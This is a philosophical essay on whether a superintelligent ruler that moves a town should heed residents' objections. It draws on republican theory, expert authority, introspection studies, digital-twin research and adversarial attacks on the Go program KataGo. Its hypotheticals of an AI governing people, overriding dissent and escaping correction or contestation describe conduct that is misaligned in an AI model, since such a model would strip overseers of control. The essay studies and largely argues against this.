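The fact that people still disagree after the ruler explains its reasoning is informative only if the explanation is more likely to persuade those who are wrong. If the ruler could argue people out of sound objections just as easily, it would do better to rely on what they said before they heard the explanation.

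### Humility, and explaining objections away

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, thinks we could probably design a superintelligence to take dissent from weaker reasoners seriously. His model is a professor teaching undergraduates about Kant. The professor knows far more than the students and could out-argue any of them, but can still accept that a student might be right on some point of interpretation. Schwitzgebel suggests that one way to stay humble is to imagine an expert who disagrees, so a superintelligence could imagine another superintelligence with the opposite view.

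Schwitzgebel also wants the AI to be cautious, testing its plans in small steps, and "multilateral", seeking the support of people and other AI systems without manipulating them. He worries about agents that simply do whatever they calculate to be best, because a plan that needs only one agent can go ahead even when 99% of those with a view think it a mistake. He also doubts that a superintelligence could foresee everything, because if there were several, one might be able to predict another only by carrying out all of its reasoning.

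A ruler that is right nine times in ten when it is 90% confident already allows for its errors, so more humility would not improve it. Humility would help an overconfident ruler, but imagining a critic is still a poor substitute for hearing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar reply by the philosopher David Christensen, that a merely possible disagreement shows only that we are fallible, which we already knew, while an actual one shows that somebody has made a mistake.

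The student and the imagined expert work better together, because the student supplies a real objection and the expert makes the best case for it. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Jared Harris describes the professor doing roughly this, by looking for a way the student's remark could be true. Without that step, the professor can easily defeat the student's version of an argument, but this proves little about the argument itself.

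A steadfast philosopher could answer that the ruler need not go to this trouble. Priest agrees that a superior may dismiss an objection when the superior can see where the other person went wrong, and a superintelligence could usually explain why people disagreed with it. It might not even need to find the mistake. Frances (2012), in *Discovering Disagreeing Epistemic Peers and Superiors*, imagines 200 people adding a list of numbers. You are one of 192 who get 540. Your best friend, who is much better at arithmetic, gets 530 and sticks to it after hearing everyone else's answer. Frances thinks you can reasonably keep your answer without knowing what your friend did wrong, because one odd slip is more likely than the same slip by 192 people.

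This supports dismissing some dissenters, but the lone dissenter in the story is the strongest reasoner in the group. A ruler that overrides a whole town is more like the friend than like you. The ruler might still be right, because its advantage over the town would be far greater than the friend's, and deciding whether to move a town takes more than simple addition. But its superior reasoning alone would not show that it is right.

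The bigger difficulty is that a clever enough ruler could also explain away true objections. For example, it could attribute them to the residents' attachment to familiar places, which they would feel whether or not the move was bad. Mulligan's *A Bayesian solution to Hallsson's puzzle* describes a related worry raised by the philosopher Bjørn Hallsson. When people reason towards a political conclusion they want, those with greater ability and knowledge do so more powerfully. A superintelligence need not have this failing, but if it did, its explanations would be very convincing.

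One remedy is a principle philosophers call Independence, which forbids dismissing people's opinions because they disagree with you. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the philosopher Thomas Kelly's objection that if you set aside all your evidence that the Holocaust happened, you would have little reason left to discount someone who denies it.

Under Bayes's law, the ruler can use its evidence but should count it only once. Its reasons for favouring the move are already included in its 90% confidence, and they don't affect how likely the residents would be to object if the move were bad. If the ruler also gives the residents' objection less weight because it is sure they are wrong, it counts those reasons twice. In the Holocaust case, the evidence that it happened makes the starting odds so high that a denial barely changes them.

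To discount the objection further, the ruler needs separate evidence that the residents are mistaken. Priest borrows an example in which a colleague insists that a meeting is on Thursday, but you have been told it is on Friday. You may ignore the colleague if you also know that someone gave them the wrong time as a joke. In the valley, the evidence might be a record of the residents protesting just as strongly against earlier moves that they later agreed had been good for them. Without such evidence, their attachment to the valley explains why they might object to a good move, but it is no reason for the ruler to think that this move is good.

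## The case for a power to contest, informative or not

Suppose the ruler gives every objection the weight it deserves, and is right that the move will be good for the valley's residents. Some of them may still say the decision was never the ruler's to make. The ruler can't answer them by pointing out how carefully it listened, because it listened by choice and could stop whenever it liked. People who take this complaint seriously think the governed need an effective power to contest their ruler's decisions, meaning the power to change or block them, even if their objections teach the ruler nothing.

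### The kindly master

The best-known defence of this view comes from republicanism, a political tradition that looks back to ancient Rome. Its leading contemporary exponent, the philosopher Philip Pettit, defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not they use it. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) builds on Isaiah Berlin's image of a free choice as one in which every door is open, including the doors a person has no wish to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close any door at will, because a person would then walk through an open door only because the doorkeeper let them.

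The standard example is the slave of a kindly master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes one who learns to read his master's moods and stays on his good side, and so suffers less and less interference. His life improves, but it seems wrong to say that he is becoming free. A law that cut the master's power would make the slave freer, even if the master had never meant to use that power. Republicans therefore try to reduce the master's power rather than improve his character. By this standard, building an AI that wants only what is good for people would give them a better master without making them freer.

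Interference does not dominate people who control it. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at a day's notice, even if she pleads for them sooner. Bob interferes when he refuses her, but he is following her instructions. Pettit thinks a state's laws can be like this if the people share equally in controlling the state. People will still lose some decisions, and his "tough-luck test" requires that they be able to put the result down to bad luck, without suspecting a will that was hostile or indifferent to them. A resident who lost a fair vote on moving the town could do that, whereas one whom the ruler overruled would have to trust in the ruler's goodwill.

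None of this requires giving each person a veto. Pettit wants elections, rules that make officials justify their decisions by reasons everyone accepts as relevant, and ways to challenge the government in the courts, the media and the streets. He also wants independent bodies, such as a statistics bureau, to tell people how the government is performing. Even a limited power to contest would be worth having. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) explains that, on the republican view, any domination takes away some freedom, so any reduction in it restores some.

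### The pets of a superintelligence

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it and, with luck, might become their pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this future would be unacceptable even if the superintelligence were friendly. A pet whose kind owner gives it the run of the house can still run and play only as long as the owner allows it.

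Sparrow argues that a friendly AI could consult people before it acted and still dominate them. On this account, power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". The government must listen to reasons, and people must be able to check it when its own reasons fail to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could listen as well as anyone, but people who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If so, it could take in all the information in people's objections and they would still have no leverage over it.

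Sparrow holds that people would be unfree if an AI could harm them should it ever want to, even if it were certain never to turn against them. He admits that this case stretches republican intuitions to their limits. In his view, people would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could build such an AI, and warns that making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests.

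The argument is weakest against a perfectly reliable ruler. Critics have long suspected that non-domination is only an obscure name for security against interference, which such a ruler would provide. Republicans can reply that people would still have a master, but anyone who doesn't already mind having a perfect master has little reason to be persuaded. The argument is stronger against any ruler people could actually have, because they would have no guarantee of its reliability, or no way to check that guarantee.

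Another objection is that parents have a great deal of uncontrolled power over their children, and few people want to abolish parenthood. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that the relationship improved when the law gave children rights against their parents. Children also grow up, whereas the residents would never catch up with the ruler.

Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that the ideal contradicts itself. People need enough power to resist their government, but a people with that much power could dominate any individual. A town strong enough to block the ruler's move could also stop the families who want to go from leaving. Pettit replies that people could gather broad support only for complaints against the government. That seems optimistic, since majorities have often united against minorities. Pettit also wants to entrench basic liberties so that an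 ordinary majority can't remove them, which would give the families some protection.

### Knowing best and being in charge

Republicans worry about what the ruler's power does to people's freedom. A separate worry is where the ruler's right to rule would come from. Philosophers call the right to rule "authority", and they call institutions "legitimate" when they hold and use power rightfully. A superintelligent ruler might seem to have an obvious claim to authority because it knows best.

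The philosopher David Estlund calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy. In a 2006 exchange in Cato Unbound, he asked the economist Bryan Caplan, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" (*The Expert/Boss Fallacy*). He explained in *On Bosses* that the question can sometimes have a good answer, but "because I know best" isn't one. Caplan responded in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that this answer was at least better than "because there are more of us".

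Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, compares political experts with doctors. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund thinks any justification for coercing people must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view, which excludes the crazy and the vicious but includes many views that are merely wrong. Even if the pope had a direct line to God's will, Estlund says, that would not justify coercing atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Similarly, if residents can reasonably doubt that the ruler knows what is good for the valley, the ruler's knowledge does not give it authority over them, even if their doubts are mistaken.

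Viehoff (2016) reports in *Authority and Expertise* that critics doubt whether qualified views can be separated from disqualified ones in a principled way, or whether the requirement rules out government by experts. A superintelligence would make the second doubt more pressing, because after enough correct predictions it might be unreasonable to question the ruler's engineering, though perhaps still reasonable to question its view of what makes a town worth keeping.

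Estlund's own case for democracy also depends partly on people's judgments being informative. He likens an election to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong. A vigilante, for example, may not punish someone whom a jury mistakenly acquitted. Trials have this authority because they tend to reach the right verdict. A coin toss would also treat everyone equally, but nobody thinks it would have the same authority. If people's judgments were no better than chance, Estlund would still deny that the ruler's expertise gave it the right to rule, but his argument for letting the people decide would fail.

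### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends a theory more favourable to the ruler. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do better than using their own judgment would. Getting the matter right must also be more important than deciding for oneself, which might exclude choosing a spouse. Viehoff gives the example of a plane passenger who has a heart attack. A doctor on board can't carry out the treatment but can tell you how to. You ought to do as the doctor says, even if you don't understand the reasons for each step. If the valley were about to flood, the residents might have the same kind of reason to obey an order to leave.

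An instrumentalist goes further and holds that a government needs only good results to be legitimate. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, imagines an "algocrat", an AI that governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. If it reliably governed better than people could, and was safe from bias and hacking, a consistent instrumentalist would have to accept a moral obligation to hand it power. Appealing to equality may not help democracy's defenders, because an algocrat's rule would not place some people above others, and the algocrat would not live among them enjoying the privileges of office. Defenders could still say that people would feel like strangers in a society they had not helped make, but Lechterman thinks many might accept that in return for much less injustice. In a 2021 survey that he cites, 51% of Europeans and over 75% of Chinese respondents already supported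 replacing at least some politicians with AI.

The best reply is that someone other than the ruler must be able to judge the results. According to Viehoff, obeying an expert makes up for people's poor judgment only if they can recognise the expert more reliably than they can work out what to do themselves. Often they can. Someone who can't make a shoe, for example, can still tell whether one fits. Moral expertise is different, because people can judge someone's moral record only by their own moral views. A resident who thinks it wrong to abandon the town's graves will count the move against the ruler, while a neighbour who disagrees will count it in the ruler's favour. People with different values would therefore choose different moral experts, and no expert would have authority over them all.

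Even the factual record may be hard to check. Suppose the ruler reports, ten years after the move, that nearly every family is better off. To test this, someone has to decide what counts as better off and estimate how the families would have fared if they had stayed. Rost points out that a far superior ruler would change the conditions this estimate depends on, and could shape the measures people used to judge the ruler. It might also be the only one able to tell whether those measures captured what people value. The instrumentalist would then have only the ruler's word that the results were good.

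This reply gives even people who care only about results a reason to want independent judges. It has less force while the gap remains bounded. If people can see for themselves that the ruler's flood defences work, Raz has a good case for its authority over flood defences, and Pettit's objection to having a master is the main one left.

### Checks that fail together

Rost examines what happens to a whole system of checks when people can no longer judge their ruler. In this analysis, a constitution restricts the ruler to certain subjects, and human institutions may suspend or dissolve it and must regularly renew its mandate. Rost sets six requirements, tries each on an existing institution, and then applies it to this ruler. A failure is structural if it would remain no matter how the ruler was built.

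| Requirement | Existing case | Result under a radical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: people can assess the reasons behind its decisions | A secret risk score in criminal sentencing | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability: it explains itself and faces sanctions | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is disputed |
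| Non-domination: people can effectively contest its decisions | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity: it decides only what lower levels of government cannot | The EU's "yellow card" | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience: the rest of government survives if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

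The verdict on legitimacy depends on whether the ruler's reasoning is opaque or incomprehensible. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, with warnings about its limits, even though the developer kept secret how it worked. That reasoning was opaque, but anyone allowed to see it could have understood it. Reasoning is incomprehensible if people couldn't follow it even with full access. Rost expects a superintelligent ruler's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because its advantage would come from thinking that people can't do. This may be too pessimistic, since people can often follow a solution they could never have found. If the ruler's reasoning proved merely opaque, better tools for reading it might solve the problem.

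Under a bounded gap, one check can make up for another. A central bank may reveal little about its reasoning but still have to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can replace its leaders. Rost argues that under a radical gap, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together, because each requires someone who can evaluate the ruler independently. The other three would fail for separate reasons. In the valley, a court, a council and a newspaper might all examine the planned move. If each had to rely on the ruler's account of the move's effects, approval from all three would be worth little more than approval from one.

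A formal right to object can be weak even when the gap is small. Under the EU's Lisbon Treaty, national parliaments can object that a proposed law deals with something member states should handle themselves. If objections representing a third of the parliaments' votes arrive within eight weeks, they trigger a "yellow card", and the European Commission must review the proposal but may keep it unchanged. Parliaments first reached this threshold in 2012, when twelve of them opposed Monti II, a draft regulation on the right to collective action, including strikes. The Commission withdrew the draft but did not accept their objections. It said the draft lacked political support in the Council, where national governments vote. Rost concludes that the challenge succeeded only because political conditions already favoured withdrawal. The parliaments could force a review, but the pressure to withdraw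 came from governments that could refuse to pass the law.

A sceptic could say that a superintelligent ruler was bound to fail the requirements in Rost's framework, because they come from theories that assume people can understand and contest their rulers. Rost answers that existing institutions get mixed results, with central banks doing well on accountability and the sentencing score doing badly on legitimacy. This shows that the framework can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a ruler beyond human understanding could ever pass. An instrumentalist could therefore accept the whole analysis and still reject the requirements.

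### What the power might cost

The argument from non-domination shows why people might be owed a power to contest, but not that they would use it well. For example, if the valley's residents could veto the move but judged wrongly 40% of the time, the veto would lower the average value of such decisions from 5 points to 3.8, and the loss would be larger under a more reliable ruler. A power to delay the move or demand an independent review would probably lose less value, but it would also leave the residents more subject to the ruler's will.

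Republicans can accept such losses, because they value freedom for more than its effect on decisions. But freedom is one good among several, and a large enough loss could outweigh it. Even Sparrow, who thinks the danger to freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence, accepts that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets.

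## What people know about their own lives

Giving the residents a veto does more harm the more often they are wrong, and people seem least likely to be wrong about their own lives. If they know some things that no observer could find out, the ruler could never be fully informed and could always learn something new from their objections.

People may know how their experiences feel, what they value, and local facts about their circumstances, such as which cellars flood in spring. They could know more than the ruler about one of these but not the others.

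### Mill and Hayek

The classic source for the first two claims is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that the most ordinary person has far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else. When society overrules people for their own good, it relies on general presumptions, which may be false, or may be true in general but wrong for a particular person. People's tastes and needs also differ. Mill says that a man can't get a coat that fits unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that fitting him with a life is no easier.

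Mill was comparing individuals with their neighbours and officials. A ruler that had followed someone's pulse, purchases and conversations for decades would need to rely much less on general presumptions. Mill also did not apply his principle to children or to societies he considered backward, and a superintelligent ruler might put all of humanity in the same class.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that almost everyone knows something about their time and place that nobody else knows, such as that a machine is standing idle or that a ship is about to sail half empty. Central planners work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter a great deal to a specific decision. He therefore wanted to leave decisions to people familiar with the circumstances, who could learn from prices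 what was happening elsewhere.

This is the weakest of the three claims against a superintelligence, because anyone in the same place could learn the same facts. A ruler with sensors everywhere would not need to lump different cases together. But Hayek also thought the main difficulty was adapting quickly to change, and residents might keep some advantage there. For example, the owner of a flooded cellar will usually find out before the ruler does, unless the ruler monitors every cellar.

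### How well people know themselves

Philosophers call a person's special ability to know their own mind "privileged access". Psychologists have found many cases in which it fails. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason, and almost all denied that the position had mattered.

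Schwitzgebel, the philosopher who proposed the humble superintelligence, argues in a 2008 paper on naive introspection that people are often wrong about their current experience as well as its causes. For example, most people think they see a wide area clearly, but they see fine detail only in a small patch near the centre of their gaze.

In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported a stranger failure, which they called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In some trials, they used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected photograph. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that people objected in only 13% of these trials. In most of the others, they gave reasons for a choice they had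 not made.

Detection rates vary a lot between studies. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people noticed 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones. Participants in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* noticed 40.5% of changes to ratings they had given. The teenagers in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reported about 10% of swaps immediately, but more than half when asked afterwards.

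That last gap suggests that people may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi and colleagues tested this by having 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and swapping eight of each person's choices. People reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. The experimenters then revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped choices. Across both kinds of report, people detected 92% of the swaps. Few of these were lucky guesses, because people wrongly picked out only about 3% of the choices that had not been swapped. Their pupils also widened at swaps they did not report at the time.

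Ten of the participants reported no swaps during the experiment, but later identified an average of 6.7 out of eight. Nine of the ten had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons to fit them. This shows that someone can know what they chose and still fluently defend something else, though it does not prove that people noticed the swaps in 2005, when the experimenters used a convincing magic trick. A ruler that asked the residents to explain their choices could be badly misled by their answers.

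### What survives

Most of this evidence is about reasons. People often misreport why they chose something or why something hurts, but seldom whether it hurts. Even Schwitzgebel treats severe pain as one of the easier cases for introspection. If a resident blames her headaches on the new town's water and the ruler proves that the water is clean, she still has headaches. The ruler should therefore give more weight to her complaint than to her explanation, and shouldn't drop the complaint just because it has refuted the explanation.

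Before the ruler could measure pain in a person's brain instead of relying on her report, it would have to learn which brain activity goes with pain. For that, it would need people to tell it or show it when they were in pain. It might then be able to correct an individual's mistakes, but only by relying on what other people had reported.

Conitzer considers an AI that is far more intelligent than us but has no access to what it is like to be human. He compares it to a brilliant colour scientist who has lived only in a black-and-white environment and does not know what it is like to see red. People would have something to teach such an AI, but he notes that they might be able to teach it enough at the start. If so, the ruler would need human reports at first but might learn little from later ones.

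The valley's residents know better than anyone else how they feel now, but when they object to a planned move, they are partly predicting how they will feel later. A ruler that had studied a hundred relocated towns might predict this better than they could. Their reports would be most useful after the move, when it might be too late to reverse it.

Statements about values are harder to classify. Someone who says "I would rather be poorer and stay near the graves" may be predicting their own happiness, in which case the ruler could know better. Or they may be stating what they care about, whether or not it makes them happy. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the ruler can't work out from behaviour alone which of a person's choices are mistakes, so it needs some other guide to what that person cares about. The person's considered opinion is an obvious candidate, though circumstances can distort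 that too.

### How well AI predicts individuals

A defender of the ruler could say that none of this matters if an AI can work out what each person would say. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early attempt to do this. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model, told it to imitate that person, and asked it 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The model chose the person's answer 69% of the time. When the people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their answers, so the model did 85% as well as they did.

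That is limited evidence that the model knew them well, because a model given only each person's age, gender, race and political ideology did 71% as well. In a revised version of the study, the figures are 86% for a model given both interviews and surveys and 74% for one given only demographic facts.

An AI can get a high score by knowing what people in general say. Suppose 4,000 of the valley's 10,000 residents would object to the move. An AI that predicted "no objection" for every resident would be right 60% of the time and miss every objector.

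Researchers have since separated these two kinds of knowledge in tests of "digital twins", AI models of particular people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the twins and the people. They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's on the response scale, with 1 for a perfect match. They also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

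| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The extra answers made the twins slightly better at telling people apart but hardly any closer to what each person said. The twins were not especially reliable about groups either, since their average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread.

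*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examines how people's answers differ from the average answer to each question. In four datasets, AI predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of this variation. Predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than the AI in all four.

People's inconsistency does not explain the failure. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation between people was stable. Most of that stable variation was specific to particular questions, as someone might love jazz and hate cilantro. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this question-specific variation, compared with about 10% for the AI.

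Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found much the same in Europe. They used two AI models to simulate 14,000 people from 28 countries. The models' answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the typical answer for someone with a given profile, but only at 0.26 to 0.28 with the answer of the person they were supposed to represent. Real people's answers correlated at 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile, so the models' answers were more typical of each kind of person than the people's own answers were. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, likewise found that digital twins can reproduce average effects while showing little about which individuals differ from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models predict personality scores, with GPT-4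 a partial exception.

A superintelligent ruler would surely do better than the twins. Models more capable than most of those tested already exist, though newer models did not reliably beat older ones in the tests. The twins also failed to use all the information they had. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the same personal records, along with other people's answers to the question. In the dataset with repeated answers, the statistical model accounted for 15% of the variation between people, compared with the AI's 5%. A ruler could use other people's answers too. The AI was also much better at predicting which policies people would support than at predicting most other answers, and a question about a plan to move a town is more like a policy question than a question about whether someone likes jazz.

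For a decision about the whole town, the ruler may only need to know how people will react on average. Individual differences matter more if the ruler can let some families stay, or if a few residents know something the rest do not. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with moderate politics, higher incomes and more education, so the people they misjudge most may include many of those most likely to dissent. The twins were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they represented, so a ruler that consulted twins about its own rule might get too favourable an answer.

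People's reports would still be necessary if prediction improved, because the twins were built from interviews and questionnaires. Predicting an answer also doesn't show that the answer is correct. For example, someone can predict that a friend will say "I'm fine" without knowing whether it's true. And a predicted answer doesn't reveal how a person will feel once a decision takes effect.

### Learning from subjects that cannot argue

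In animal welfare science, a far more capable party learns from subjects that can't explain themselves. Many broilers, which are chickens raised for meat, go lame. It is hard to tell from their gait whether they are in pain, since a stiff joint could make a bird limp without hurting.

In *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, Danbury and colleagues (2000) offered lame and healthy birds two feeds, one of which contained the painkiller carprofen. Lame birds ate significantly more of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and its share of their diet rose with the severity of their lameness. The birds only had to find that one feed left them better off, without knowing what a painkiller was.

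Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens*, healthy birds crossed an obstacle course in about 11 seconds with or without the drug. Lame birds took about 34 seconds without it and 18 with it.

The scientists still had to interpret what the birds did. *Thermal Nociceptive Threshold Testing Detects Altered Sensory Processing in Broiler Chickens* cautions that carprofen also reduces inflammation, so lame birds might move better on it without feeling less pain. Caplen, Baker and colleagues (2013) point out a problem with the feeding experiment in *Thermal nociception as a measure of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug effectiveness*. The lame birds did not have more of the drug in their blood at the end than the healthy ones. They add that chickens may hide pain, because a prey animal that shows weakness attracts predators.

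Caplen and colleagues therefore tried a different test. They inflamed one leg joint in some birds and slowly warmed the skin nearby until the bird moved. Birds with an inflamed joint moved at a lower temperature than healthy birds, and painkillers removed the difference. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that lameness is painful, though no single one shows how much lame chickens suffer.

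This is encouraging for the residents, who can make choices as the chickens did and can also talk. It suggests that a ruler could learn a lot by offering people real alternatives and watching what they choose, even if it thought little of their reasons. But the scientists decided which options the chickens had. Rapid growth is associated with lameness in broilers, and a bird can choose between two feeds but can't ask for a slower-growing breed. Its behaviour can show that something is wrong without showing which decision caused it.

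### Options the weaker party has no concepts for

The residents at least know what it means to move house. In Conitzer's story of humans who serve ants, the council has to make a choice for the ants that the ants couldn't understand at all. It decides that the ants would probably like some of them to travel at close to the speed of light. Time would pass more slowly for the travellers, so they would see other colonies develop at high speed.

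Here the council can learn very little from what the ants know about their own lives. The ants know what they like about an anthill, but the council can't infer from this whether they would want to watch other anthills age. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that could understand the offer would be very different creatures and might want different things. The council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be acting on its own theory of what is good for ants.

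He also considers a rule of leaving alone whatever the ants care about most. In that story, humans treat the anthill as sacred and spread across the galaxy to protect it, while the ants stay on Earth, unaware that other planets exist. The rule protects what the ants already value but excludes anything they might have come to value, such as life on another planet in a slightly different kind of anthill.

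A ruler separated from people by a radical gap might face the same difficulty if it could offer them a way of living that no human had imagined. Their objections would be good evidence of what they valued in their present lives but weak evidence about the alternative. A small trial would help if volunteers could return and report how it felt, and if the experience had not changed what they wanted. An ant on the spaceship could also provide some evidence, since it might behave as if it were in distress, but it couldn't ask to go home because it wouldn't know it was on a spaceship.

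## Telling correct objections from mistaken ones

People can object to a superintelligent ruler's plans, but the ruler still has to decide whether they are right. Suppose it receives 120 objections to various plans, and 25 are correct. It recognises 20 of these as correct and drops the plans. It overrules the other 100 objections, although five are correct for reasons it can't recognise. It therefore records 20 correct objections and 100 mistaken ones. Its records would be the same if none of those 100 had been correct, or if 50 had been.

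The five objections fall into a blind spot, an area where the ruler's judgment fails without the ruler noticing. The ruler finds no merit in correct objections there, just as it finds none in mistaken ones. So it can't learn from its own verdicts how often it is wrong to overrule people, and reviewing them with the same judgment won't help.

Very capable systems can have blind spots of this kind. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their program plays so badly that amateurs beat it, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one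 move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games without a computer's help.

Searching more deeply helped KataGo only a little, and it still lost 72% of games when it searched ten million positions before each move. Its developer then trained it on positions of this kind, which stopped the original attack, but a retrained attacker beat it again. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a later attacker won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, even when that version searched deeply.

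These blind spots may seldom matter in ordinary play, since Go players had used KataGo for years without anyone exploiting this one. But a game of Go ends in a clear win or loss, and a ruler that relocates a town may never get a result that clear.

### What a trial is worth

Let p be the chance that the valley's objectors are right and the move would be bad. Going ahead is worth 10 × (1 − p) − 40p, or 10 − 50p, and dropping the plan is worth 0. If those are the only choices, the ruler should drop the plan only when p is above 20%.

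Suppose the ruler can run a trial that uses up 1 point, does no lasting harm and always reveals whether the move is good. The town moves only if the move is good, so the trial is worth 10 × (1 − p) − 1, or 9 − 10p. Running the trial is better than going ahead without it whenever p is above 2.5%.

| Chance that the objectors are right | Value of going ahead | Value of a trial | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
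| 1% | 9.5 | 8.9 | Go ahead |
| 2.5% | 8.75 | 8.75 | Either |
| 5% | 7.5 | 8.5 | Trial |
| 10% | 5 | 8 | Trial |
| 20% | 0 | 7 | Trial |
| 50% | −15 | 4 | Trial |

If 5% of the objections that the ruler overrules are correct, that is far too few to justify dropping every disputed plan, but twice as many as are needed to justify a trial. The ruler can therefore take objectors seriously while still thinking they are almost certainly wrong.

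Real trials miss some bad moves. If a trial exposes only half of them, but never marks a good move as bad, the threshold doubles to 5%. If it exposes only a tenth, it is never worth what it takes to run in this example.

A trial must also be reversible. If the ruler has to demolish the old town to find out whether people like the new one, it learns the answer too late to prevent the loss of 40. It must then choose between going ahead and dropping the plan, and the threshold is again 20%. When p is 10%, losing the option of a trial lowers the expected value by 3 points. Sometimes the ruler can limit the damage by starting small. If it permanently moves a tenth of the town, and a bad move does a tenth of the harm, the trial is worthwhile when p is above about 2.8%. This isn't possible with a dam, which floods the whole valley or none of it.

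### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government said the effects would be negligible. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks, and in July extended the ban indefinitely. Nisbet (2026) reports in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that the last restrictions ended in 2012, after 26 years.

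The three-week forecast was reasonable given its assumptions. Lambs excrete half of their caesium about every 12 days, so a lamb 50% over the legal limit would fall below it in about a week if it ate clean grass. Scientists expected the grass to be clean because they had learned from lowland clay that caesium binds to soil and stays there. But in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, caesium stays mobile, so roots took it up and the sheep kept eating it. The scientists took about two years to work this out.

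The sociologist Brian Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), drew on long interviews with the farmers. Their knowledge of sheep and grass let them see flaws in the plans that officials built on the forecast, although they had not discovered the error about the soil. For example, scientists fenced sheep into plots spread with a mineral called bentonite to test whether it would keep caesium out of the animals. The farmers told them that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition in a pen, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

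Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley pasture for longer. Hill farmers knew that valley grass is scarce. One said it would "be reduced to a desert in days", which would harm the next year's lambs too. Farmers who took the advice could lose their compensation because they had not sold within the set period.

The farmers were only partly right about where the caesium came from. Many suspected Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex where the extent of a 1957 fire had been covered up. Scientists replied, much too confidently, that the mix of caesium isotopes clearly pointed to Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from there, and that the rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

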